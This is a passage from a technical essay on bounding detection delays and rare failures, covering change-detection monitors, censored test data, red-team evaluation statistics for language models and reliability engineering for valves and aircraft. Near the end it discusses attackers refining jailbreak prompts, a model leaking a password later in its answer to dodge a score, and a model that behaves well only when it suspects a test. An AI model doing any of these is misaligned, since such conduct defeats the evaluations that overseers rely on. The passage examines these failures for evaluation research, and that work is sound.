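| Rising threshold, r = 2 | 16 | at most 1% | 26.1 | 58 |

When δ_D is one in 1,000, the leading terms of the lower bound total 11 days. Huang and Veeravalli's upper bound for their own monitor with r = 2 is 72 days. They describe the lower bound as very loose, and the actual latency in their simulations, which ran 200,000 trials for each setting, was closer to the upper bound. They think the most likely reason for the looseness is that the lower bound also covers monitors that are given the horizon. In the table, giving the monitor the horizon reduces the threshold from 12 or 16 to 9.

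The rising-threshold monitors may never give a false alarm, so both have an infinite average run length (ARL). Comparing their ARLs would not show that one is a week slower than the other on average.

All these delays are for a change that raises the warning rate to 80%. With a constant threshold of 9, a change to 50% takes 90 days to detect on average, and a change to 40% takes 517 days. If 1% of changes are to 40% and the rest are to 80%, the mean delay rises only from 14 to 19 days. A latency guarantee therefore needs a detection floor, which here is the smallest change it covers.

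*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) also covers the case where neither distribution is known. The monitor then compares the average before each possible change point with the average after it. This requires an initial period in which the system is certain to be safe. For fixed δ_F and δ_D, the length of this period and the latency bound are both proportional to (log H)/Δ², where Δ is the shift in the mean.

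For the daily check, with a shift from 20% to 80%, the formulas require 779 days of safe operation and then guarantee detection within another 779 days. The constants are probably loose, but the monitor does need a safe baseline, because there is no change to detect if the agent was already unsafe when monitoring began.

### E-detectors

Basic CUSUM requires exact distributions for the safe and unsafe conditions. An *e-detector* is a more general score that can work with much weaker assumptions. It starts at zero, is never negative, and satisfies one condition: if nothing has changed, then for every stopping time σ, however an observer decides when to look, the expected score at σ is at most the expected value of σ.

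One example is the *Shiryaev–Roberts score*, which equals the fortune of a gambler who adds a fresh dollar each day and bets everything on the change having happened. Each observation multiplies the whole fortune by the likelihood ratio. These bets are fair while the system is safe, so the expected fortune equals the number of dollars put in. In the 12-day run above, a warning multiplies the fortune by 4 and a day without one divides it by 4. The fortune is $5 after the warning on day 2, $0.35 on day 6, and $510 on day 12. With a threshold of $500, this monitor raises its alarm on the same day as CUSUM.

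If a monitor raises the alarm when an e-detector reaches b, its ARL is at least b. The score at the alarm is at least b, and its expected value can't exceed the expected time of the alarm. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, emphasizes that the same condition also limits early false alarms:

P(τ ≤ t) ≤ t/b for every t, if nothing has changed.

To prove this, we stop at the alarm or at time t, whichever comes first. The expected score is then at least b × P(τ ≤ t), and the expected stopping time is at most t. With b = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm on the first day is at most one in 1,000. The monitor that gives a false alarm on the first day half the time exceeds this bound by a factor of 500, although its ARL is also 1,000.

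A requirement on the ARL alone allows such a monitor because very late alarms in some runs can offset very early ones in others. Ramdas describes a practical example for normally distributed data that has an ARL of 100 but gives a false alarm at the first observation with probability 10%. If the mean has already shifted by one standard deviation at the start, this monitor detects the shift at the first observation with probability 39%. No monitor that satisfies the supplementary bound can exceed 9%. In exchange, Ramdas's monitor is less sensitive later, with a Lorden delay of 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. An engineer who expects most faults at start-up might reasonably accept this, but the ARL alone doesn't show that this trade-off was made.

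Ramdas also proves a stronger bound, in which a stopping time σ replaces the fixed time t:

P(τ ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/b.

The stronger bound matters when the operator decides how long to watch based on what has happened so far. In one of Ramdas's examples, b is 10 and a coin is tossed on day one. If it lands heads, a false alarm comes at random within the first five days; if tails, it comes on day 20. The chance of a false alarm by day t is at most t/10 for every fixed t. But an operator who sees the coin can watch for five days after heads and one day after tails. The average is three days, so the stronger bound would allow a 30% chance of a false alarm, but the actual chance is 50%. Ramdas shows that a rule satisfies the stronger bound exactly when it consists of an e-detector and a threshold.

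With these bounds, an operator who knows the horizon H can keep the chance of a false alarm before H at or below δ_F by setting b = H/δ_F. For a horizon of ten years, counted in days, and a δ_F of 1%, b is 365,000. The bounds don't limit detection delay, so a monitor still needs a separate latency guarantee.

### What an unlimited horizon costs

The bound t/b is useless once t reaches b, and most monitors with a finite ARL will eventually raise a false alarm. Some operators want the chance of *ever* raising one to be at most α. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, construct monitors for both requirements and compare their delays.

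For the lifetime limit, they give each possible starting day a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Later days get smaller weights, so a later change needs more evidence. If the change comes on day ν, the delay is roughly

(log(1/α) + a multiple of log ν)/I,

where I measures how much evidence each observation provides on average. A monitor with an ARL of 1/α avoids the log ν term. The rising threshold of Huang and Veeravalli has a similar cost. For the daily check, each tenfold increase in the agent's age adds about three days to the average delay with r = 1.1 and about five and a half with r = 2.

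Saha and Ramdas also find a more serious problem when nobody knows in advance which conditions are safe. Suppose a steady warning rate of 80% might be normal for some agents. A monitor with a lifetime false-alarm limit of 1% must stay silent forever on at least 99% of agents with that steady rate. Now suppose an agent's rate jumps from 20% to 80% on day 11. The chance that its first ten days contained eight or more warnings, as they typically would at a steady 80%, is about one in 13,000. After such a start, the monitor may never detect the change. In general, some early records that would lead to permanent silence at a steady 80% can also occur before a real change, so the monitor has a positive probability of never detecting the change, and the expected delay is infinite.

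Saha and Ramdas show that no monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid this problem in their setting, so they give a bound on the delay that holds with high probability. An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms avoids the problem by limiting how often they occur instead. If a false alarm would shut down an important service, a planned retirement date helps because the operator then has to limit false alarms only until that date.

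## Estimating long delays from test records

A latency guarantee for a monitor, or a deadline for a test, depends on detection rates estimated from records. Long delays are rare, so most sets of records contain few or none.

Under the mixture detector, 1% of defects are hard to find, so the chance that 100 records contain no hard defect is 0.99^100, or 37%. Such a sample averages about 50 days, half the true mean of 100, and its 95% confidence interval of about 40 to 60 days excludes the true mean. A sample with exactly one hard defect averages about 100 days, and one with two averages about 150. A tester needs 299 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one hard defect.

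### Records that end before detection

A *censored record* is one where observation ended before detection happened. Leaving such records out makes detection look faster than it is. If a team observes an exponential detector with a mean of 100 days for only 100 days, the defects detected by then take 42 days to find on average. With the mixture detector, the bias remains even after 1,000 days. The defects found by then take 51 days on average, because most of the hard ones have not yet been found.

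In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way to use censored records. The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* lowers the tail probability in steps, one at each detection. At each step, it multiplies the probability by the fraction of defects under observation just before the detection that remain undiscovered after it. A censored record counts in the denominator until it ends.

Suppose a team plants ten known defects in ten programs. Two of the programs go out of service early, on days 20 and 60, and the trial ends on day 120.

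| Day | Event | Under observation just before | Fraction still undiscovered | Estimate of P(T > t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Detection | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 12 | Detection | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 20 | Program retired | 8 | | 0.80 |
| 30 | Detection | 7 | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 45 | Detection | 6 | 5/6 | 0.57 |
| 60 | Program retired | 5 | | 0.57 |
| 80 | Detection | 4 | 3/4 | 0.43 |
| 120 | Trial ends | 3 | | 0.43 |

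The five detections average 34 days. Averaging all ten times as if every record had ended in a detection gives 61 days, which is still too low. The area under the estimated curve is already 73 days by day 120, with 43% of the defects still undiscovered, and the remaining area depends on what happens after that. If the detection rate were constant, the team could divide the total time under observation, 612 days, by the five detections to estimate a mean of 122 days. However, the part of this estimate beyond day 120 depends entirely on the assumption of a constant rate.

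The Kaplan–Meier estimate also assumes that records are cut short for reasons unrelated to how hard the defect is to find. If the company retires programs because they seem trouble-free, the records cut short belong mostly to hard defects, and the curve falls too fast.

Test records leave out natural defects that nobody has found. Planting defects solves this because testers know about every defect they planted, but planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. Testers can instead work out when each natural defect began once they have found it, but a recent defect then appears in the data only if somebody found it quickly.

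### Reading the shape of the tail

Two plots help to tell an exponential tail from a power law. A *log-log plot* shows the logarithm of P(T > t) against the logarithm of t. A power law with exponent κ eventually becomes a straight line with slope −κ, while an exponential tail keeps bending downward. (Plotting the logarithm of P(T > t) against t itself makes the exponential tail straight.)

A *mean-excess plot* shows the average remaining wait for defects that have already lasted u days, plotted against u. The plot is flat for the exponential detector and rises in a straight line for the Lomax detector. For the mixture, it climbs from 100 days to about 1,800 days by u = 200, then levels off near 5,050 days.

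With real data, both plots are least reliable at long delays, where they matter most. The Lomax detector's log-log slope is only −0.75 at day 50 and −1.2 at day 200. It reaches −1.43 at day 1,000, when about one defect in a hundred remains. A team with 1,000 records would have about ten beyond that day, and an estimate of the exponent from ten records has a standard error of about a third of its value. An exponent of 1.5 could easily be estimated as 1 or 2. Extrapolating from day 1,000 to day 10,000 then leaves 0.1% of defects undiscovered if the estimate is 1, or 0.01% if it is 2. The mean is finite only if the exponent is above 1.

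A flat mean-excess plot can also be misleading. In the 37% of 100-record samples that contain no hard defect, the mixture's plot is roughly flat at 50 days, just as a fast exponential detector's would be. A plot can show that an exponential curve doesn't fit the observed delays, but it gives little information about a group of defects too rare to appear in the sample.

### What a clean record shows

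Test records often contain no failures. If a system fails independently with probability p on each trial, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. This is below 5% when p is above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. The 95% means that a system with a higher p would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials.

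The bound holds even if the tester decides when to stop as the results come in, because a system with failure probability p has only a 5% chance of reaching 3/p trials without a failure. It doesn't hold if the tester responds to a failure by restarting the count without fixing anything, since every restart is another chance of a lucky run. The bound also covers only the failures that the grader notices. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

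A test record with no failures can't rule out a failure rate too low for the test to detect reliably. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing language models, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is 0.57%, so it could still give up to about 5,700 harmful answers per million similar requests.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) gives a small example of how a record with no failures can make a system look safe. In its study of how language models respond to rare tool failures, no failures occurred in any of the 90 groups of up to 50 trials run at the three lowest failure rates, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Even at one in 1,000, a group of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures, so their absence reflected the number of trials and gave no information about the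 models.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean run, one with no harmful answers, should shift the odds between two possible harm rates when one is twice the other. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and half that, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the same run cuts those odds about fourteenfold, which is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer would be. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve its odds.

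Making tests more revealing can help more than adding tests. If a skilled attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur finds that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that in the one-in-1,000 example. However, an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails.

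After seeing some failures, a tester may want to know the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. The classical Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the share of trials whose outcome has appeared exactly once. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds this chance with a method that adapts to the variance in the data, while the margin in its Good–Turing comparison depends only on the sample size and the confidence level.

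### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has long required that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system and 340 years for a thousand copies running at once. The requirement is reasonable because, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

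Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined possible ways around this. Their target was ten times stricter, at a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it runs for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

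Engineers can also fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as engineers removed six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take 340,000 years on average. For the six programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

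Faster testing helps only some systems. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 1.3 years. A flight controller already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can do little to speed it up. Butler and Finelli add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what an assessor should believe after t₀ hours without failure. They describe the assessor's belief about the unknown failure rate by a gamma distribution, so the predicted time to the first failure has the same Lomax form as a pool of defects with different rates. For an assessor with no prior opinion, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

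P(T > t) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. The mean of this distribution is infinite, so the expected time to failure would look excellent even though the system has a 50% chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours.

An assessor can reach a much stronger conclusion than the test records alone support only by starting with strong beliefs, which need their own evidence. A good development process provides some of that evidence. But if the process has succeeded in all ten previous projects, an assessor with no other information should give it an 11/12 probability of succeeding in the next one, which is far below the near-certainty required.

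Littlewood and Strigini, looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), stress that they never set a fixed numerical limit, although others often cite them for one. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but with enough trials, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct. The same doubt applies to tests of language models, which can produce millions of answers quickly but need a reliable grader.

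### Conservative Bayesian inference

One response to this limit is to use prior evidence and assume as little as possible beyond it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the probability that a program has no dangerous faults. A fault-free program never fails, so the chance of surviving any number of flights is at least this probability. Flights without failures then limit how unreliable the program can be if it does have faults.

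Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a program is fault-free, and it has completed n clean flights. Under the least favorable assumption about the failure rate of a faulty version, the chance of n more clean flights is 97.4%, and the chance of 10n more is 92.7%. With no prior opinion, these chances would be 50% and 9%. Rushby and colleagues suggest extending confidence in stages. A new aircraft type flies in small numbers for six months, and its clean record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

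The floor holds only if testers have seen no failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that once they have seen one, the worst-case chance of avoiding another falls toward zero as the future period grows.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* generalizes this approach. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "90% confident that the failure rate is below ε", then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asking how many fatality-free miles would show, with 95% confidence, that a car is as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles.

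The classical method requires 275 million failure-free miles to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Suppose instead that the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% probability is on a failure rate just above the human rate, where failure-free miles reduce that probability most slowly. To reach 95% confidence, the odds in the car's favor have to rise from 9 to 19, which takes 69 million miles. If the assessor's initial confidence is only 10%, the odds have to rise from 1/9 to 19, which takes 476 million miles.

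This greatly reduces the test miles needed by someone with good prior evidence, but the method can't support a claim stricter than the ε in the prior statement, however many failure-free miles follow. It is also very sensitive to failures. To show a rate below 4.12 fatalities per billion miles after one fatality, the assessor with 90% initial confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for one who initially treats all rates as equally likely.

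Conservative assumptions can still lead to optimistic estimates. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one measure of reliability can give an optimistic result for another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that even conservative use of logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions when the logs record a safety monitor's errors without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms.

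### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A clean record contains more information if each trial shows how close the system came to failing. Analysts can extrapolate from these near misses using *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. As a sample grows, the distribution of its maximum, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families. One is for quantities with a finite upper limit, one is for power-law tails, and the *Gumbel* family is for lighter tails, such as those of the exponential and normal distributions. An analyst can therefore fit a simple curve to the highest values alone and extend it beyond the observed data.

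*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. A prompt's *elicitation probability*, p, is the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behavior. Even prompts that the model nearly always refuses can have a small positive p.

1. Measure p for each prompt in an evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
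3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

On this scale, a straight line means that −log p is multiplied by the same fraction each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is 2/3 of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to have a p of about 1.7%, although no prompt in an evaluation set of 1,000 came near that.

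Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which can be computed directly from the model's word probabilities. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the overall chance of a harmful answer. As a baseline, they fit a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

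| Quantity forecast | Average error of the tail method (powers of ten) | Average error of the baseline (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. But 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must cause much of the average error. The tail method underestimated 34% of the time and the baseline 72% of the time, and underestimates give false reassurance. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of 1.5.

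These results make the method useful for deciding where to look, but guaranteeing a deadline also requires a bound on the error, and Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates. Their longest extrapolation covers a factor of 1,000, but extrapolating from an evaluation on thousands of prompts to a deployment with billions means covering a factor of about a million.

### Estimates from inside the model

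Direct sampling can't measure very small probabilities. As Wu and Hilton (2025) point out, if an output has probability p, a sample much smaller than 1/p almost always contains no examples of it, so the sample can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Their paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compares two alternatives on small models whose internal workings they could inspect. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for oversampling them. *Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to the internal values that determine the model's next word, and uses it to estimate the probability of the rare output. Both methods beat direct sampling, and importance sampling did best.

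*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work and suggests using such estimates in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. These studies concern a single output word, which is a much narrower target than a harmful plan spread over many steps.

Other methods need no access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of each query and use the results to forecast the highest risk among n new queries. If a share F of queries has a risk at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n exceeds it is 1 − F^n. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches for the regions of prompts that cause severe behavior and estimates their probability. It also notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose resolution when events are rare enough.

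*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies three sources of error in the straight-line forecast. Random variation in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature makes it too high if the tail is lighter than exponential on the chosen scale, and too low if the tail is heavier. The forecast is also too low if the evaluation set happens to lack a rare kind of prompt, just as a detector looks fast when the sample contains no hard defects.

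The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. The models ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and each prompt was scored by the probability that the model's answer starts with an offensive word. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to about 2,000 was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had more favorable results, but their prompts all came from the same few generating instructions and so were probably more uniform.

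Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its tail follows the line. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about sixty and also made leaks much rarer. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure, since a model might learn to leak the password later in its answer, in text the score doesn't cover. They checked longer answers from two trained models and found no leaks.

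### What breaks the extrapolation

All these forecasts assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Even small differences between the distributions can matter greatly because the forecasts concern the rarest inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the deployment is large enough. When they drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest type of attack in the password game, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

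Clean records also become weaker evidence when conditions change. In the self-driving example, 69 million clean miles in one city are enough for a claim about that city. Zhao and colleagues calculate that making the same claim about a second city takes another 19 million clean miles there if the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that adding evidence from the old setting soon stops helping. With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raises the worst-case confidence only from 84% to 90%, where it levels off.

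Attackers can deliberately change the distribution of prompts by keeping the one that came closest to working, improving it and sharing it, whereas Jones and colleagues assume that attackers draw their prompts independently. If a prompt works 1% of the time, a thousand people who each try it once will almost certainly get at least one harmful answer between them, however rare that prompt was in the test data.

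A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is under evaluation, all the test results depend on that one decision, and more trials can't add more information than the decision carries. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model would recognize the test and behave well throughout. An unsafe model then has at least a 10% chance of producing a clean record, so a clean record can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of ten, however many trials it contains. The 3/n bound fails here because the trials are no longer independent.

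Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and updating the forecast as that probability rises. Real queries reflect current users, including adaptive ones, and a model is less likely to classify them as a test. But the forecast then has to give enough warning for someone to act before the first serious failure.

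## How reliability engineers limit time at risk

Makers of valves and aircraft have long dealt with dangerous faults that nobody notices until the equipment is needed. They first used averages, then added limits on how long a fault may stay hidden and how much danger it may cause in the meantime.

### Mean time between failures

The *mean time between failures* (MTBF) is the average running time from one failure of a unit to the next. A manufacturer can estimate it by dividing total running time by the number of failures. If 1,000 units run for a year and nine of them fail, the estimate is 8.76 million hours divided by nine, or about 973,000 hours (111 years), although no unit has run for more than one year.

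If a unit fails at a constant rate λ, its mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ, and it survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). Its chance of running for its full MTBF without failing is therefore e^(−1), or about 37%, whatever the rate, though buyers can easily mistake the MTBF for a lifetime they can count on. A buyer who wants a 99% chance of getting through a job without a failure can run the unit for only about 1% of its MTBF.

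The 37% figure depends on the constant rate. Engineers often model other cases with the Weibull distribution, whose tail probability is e^(−(t/s)^k). The failure rate rises with age if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Here are three products with a mean life of ten years:

| Failure rate | Chance of failing in the first year | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with age (k = 3) | 0.07% | 49% |
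| Constant (k = 1) | 9.5% | 37% |
| Falls with age (k = 0.5) | 36% | 24% |

MTBF measures how often faults arise, and the detection time T measures how long each lasts before somebody finds it. A product with an excellent MTBF can still be dangerous if its rare faults go unnoticed for years.

### Hidden faults and proof tests

A shutdown valve on a gas pipeline may stay open for years because it has to close only in an emergency. If it sticks open, the fault has no effect until then, whereas people soon notice when a water pump stops. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that automatic diagnostics can reveal almost no faults in a valve while it stays open.

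Engineers therefore operate such equipment at fixed intervals to check for hidden faults. Each check is called a *proof test*. If they test every τ hours and each test reveals every fault, no fault can stay hidden for longer than τ hours. This is a deadline guarantee with δ = 0, and it holds even if nobody knows the failure rate. Like the forced withdrawals described earlier, a proof test happens on a fixed date whether or not anything seems wrong, but equipment that passes goes back into service.

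The guarantee assumes that the test reproduces the conditions of a real emergency and reveals every fault. Rausand and Lundteigen write that the usual formulas also assume that testing causes no new faults and that repair leaves the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough to the truth.

### Probability of failure on demand

The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that protective equipment doesn't work when it is needed. Suppose a valve develops dangerous hidden faults at a rate λ of one per million hours and has a perfect test once a year, so the test interval τ is 8,760 hours. At time t after a test, the PFD is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It rises from zero just after a test to about λτ, or 0.0088, just before the next one, and averages about λτ/2, or 0.0044.

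IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For functions needed less than once a year on average, the levels depend on the average PFD. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the ranges as 0.01 to 0.1 for level 1 and 0.001 to 0.01 for level 2. Levels 3 and 4 are each ten times stricter than the level below. The valve's average of 0.0044 is in the range for level 2.

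Now suppose that the test can reveal only 90% of faults, and that the rest stay hidden until the valve is replaced after 20 years, unless an emergency exposes them first. The share of faults that a test can reveal is its *coverage*, c. With a life of τ′ hours, Rausand and Lundteigen's formula gives

average PFD = cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λτ′/2.

The revealable faults contribute 0.9 × 0.00438 = 0.0039. The others contribute 0.1 × 0.0876 = 0.0088, because they can accumulate for 20 years. The total is about 0.013, in the range for level 1. This 10% of faults now accounts for more than two thirds of the risk, much as the hard 1% of defects dominated the tail of the mixture detector.

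The 20-year average also hides a steady rise in the valve's yearly average PFD, from 0.0044 in the first year to 0.021 in the twentieth. The yearly figure passes the boundary of 0.01 in the eighth year.

| Test arrangement | Average PFD | Range for | Longest time a fault can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 100% coverage | 0.0044 | Level 2 | 1 year |
| Yearly, 90% coverage | 0.0127 | Level 1 | 20 years |
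| Monthly, 90% coverage | 0.0091 | Level 2 | 20 years |
| Yearly, 95% coverage | 0.0085 | Level 2 | 20 years |
| Yearly, 90% coverage, complete overhaul after 10 years | 0.0083 | Level 2 | 10 years |

Testing monthly instead of yearly brings the valve back into the range for level 2, but some faults can still stay hidden for 20 years. Even with more frequent testing, the average PFD can't fall below 0.0088 without a better test or an earlier overhaul.

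### Two meanings of 90% coverage

A coverage of 90% can also mean that each test has a 90% chance of revealing any fault present. Lundteigen and Rausand define coverage as this kind of conditional probability in *Testing and Maintenance*. If the chance is the same at every test, regardless of earlier results, a fault stays hidden for about 0.61 years on average. The average PFD is then 0.0053, which is in the range for level 2.

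The two meanings of 90% coverage give the same result for a single test. After three tests, the chance that a fault remains undetected is one in 1,000 if each test has an independent 90% chance of revealing it, but still one in ten if the test can never detect 10% of faults. Anyone using a coverage figure therefore needs to know whether repeating the test can catch faults it missed the first time. The best check is to plant faults that the test has already missed once and see whether repeating it finds them.

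### When the average stays the same

Fully closing a valve to test it often means shutting down the plant, which is costly and carries its own risks. Operators can instead move the valve perhaps a fifth of the way, which shows whether it is stuck without interrupting production. Rausand and Lundteigen write that these partial tests can be added either to improve safety, while keeping full tests as frequent as before, or to save money by doing full tests less often, while keeping the average PFD the same.

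If the valve with the perfect yearly test also gets a partial test every two months that reveals 80% of faults, its average PFD falls from 0.0044 to 0.0015. The operator could then cut costs by doing the full test only every 4.3 years, which would bring the average back to 0.0044. A regulator who looked only at the average would miss that the 20% of faults that only a full test reveals can now stay hidden for up to 4.3 years instead of one.

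A second valve in the same pipeline greatly reduces the risk if the two valves fail independently. With perfect yearly tests, the average chance that both have failed is (λτ)²/3, or 0.000026, which is within the range for level 4. But if 5% of faults have a common cause, such as the wrong grease, that disables both valves, the average rises to about 0.00024, within the range for level 3. Those 5% of faults account for about 90% of the remaining risk. The standard includes an annex on estimating the effect of common causes in hardware (IEC, 2010).

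### Average and specific risk in aviation

Aviation rules allow at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, averaged over all flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) keeps this requirement and adds limits that apply when a hidden fault is already present.

In its 2022 proposal, the FAA distinguished average risk from specific risk. *Average risk* is the risk on a typical flight across all airplanes of a model. *Specific risk* is the risk on a particular flight due to a condition present on that flight, such as a hidden fault. Aviation engineers call hidden faults *latent failures* and failures that are apparent when they happen *active failures*.

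The proposal describes a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that crashed in 1991, killing 223 people. It took off with undetected contamination in a control valve for a thrust reverser, a device that redirects engine thrust to slow an airplane after landing. When a short circuit followed, the two faults together deployed the reverser in flight. Regulators later required a third lock on the reverser, so that a catastrophe would take three failures instead of two.

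The 2024 rule has special requirements for any catastrophe that can result from two failures, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things:

1. Adding further fault tolerance, such as a monitor or another lock, is impractical.
2. Once a latent failure has occurred, the average probability that active failures complete the catastrophe is "remote", or about one in 100,000 per flight hour at most.
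3. The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to at most one in 1,000.

To check that a single latent failure meets the limit of one in 1,000, the manufacturer multiplies the failure rate by the longest time the failure can stay hidden, which is usually the time between inspections. A part with a hidden-failure rate of one per million hours needs an inspection at least every 1,000 hours. The probability that the pipeline valve with a yearly test has failed reaches 0.0088 just before each test, almost nine times this limit, although the valve's average PFD is in the range for level 2.

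All four designs below have the same average risk of one in a billion per flight hour, but only two meet the new limits.

| Chance that the hidden fault is present | Chance of the second failure per flight hour | Meets the new limits? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | No, a flight with the hidden fault is too dangerous |
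| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | No, the hidden fault is too common |

In the third design, passengers on a ten-hour flight with the hidden fault have about a 1% chance of a catastrophe. The average risk looks acceptable only because such flights are rare. Specific risk is less of a concern in the fourth design, since a flight with the hidden fault is only ten times as dangerous as the average. But one airplane in ten is a single failure away from catastrophe, and safety depends on a failure rate so low that testing could hardly confirm it.

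The FAA's advisers based these limits on the record of existing systems, not on a tolerable amount of harm. They chose "remote" because the components typically used in such systems had shown failure rates of about one per 100,000 hours, and a stricter limit might have forced the redesign of systems with acceptable records. They chose one in 1,000 because the latent failures in their safety data very rarely exceeded it. The limits therefore mainly stop new designs from doing worse than established practice.

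### The objections

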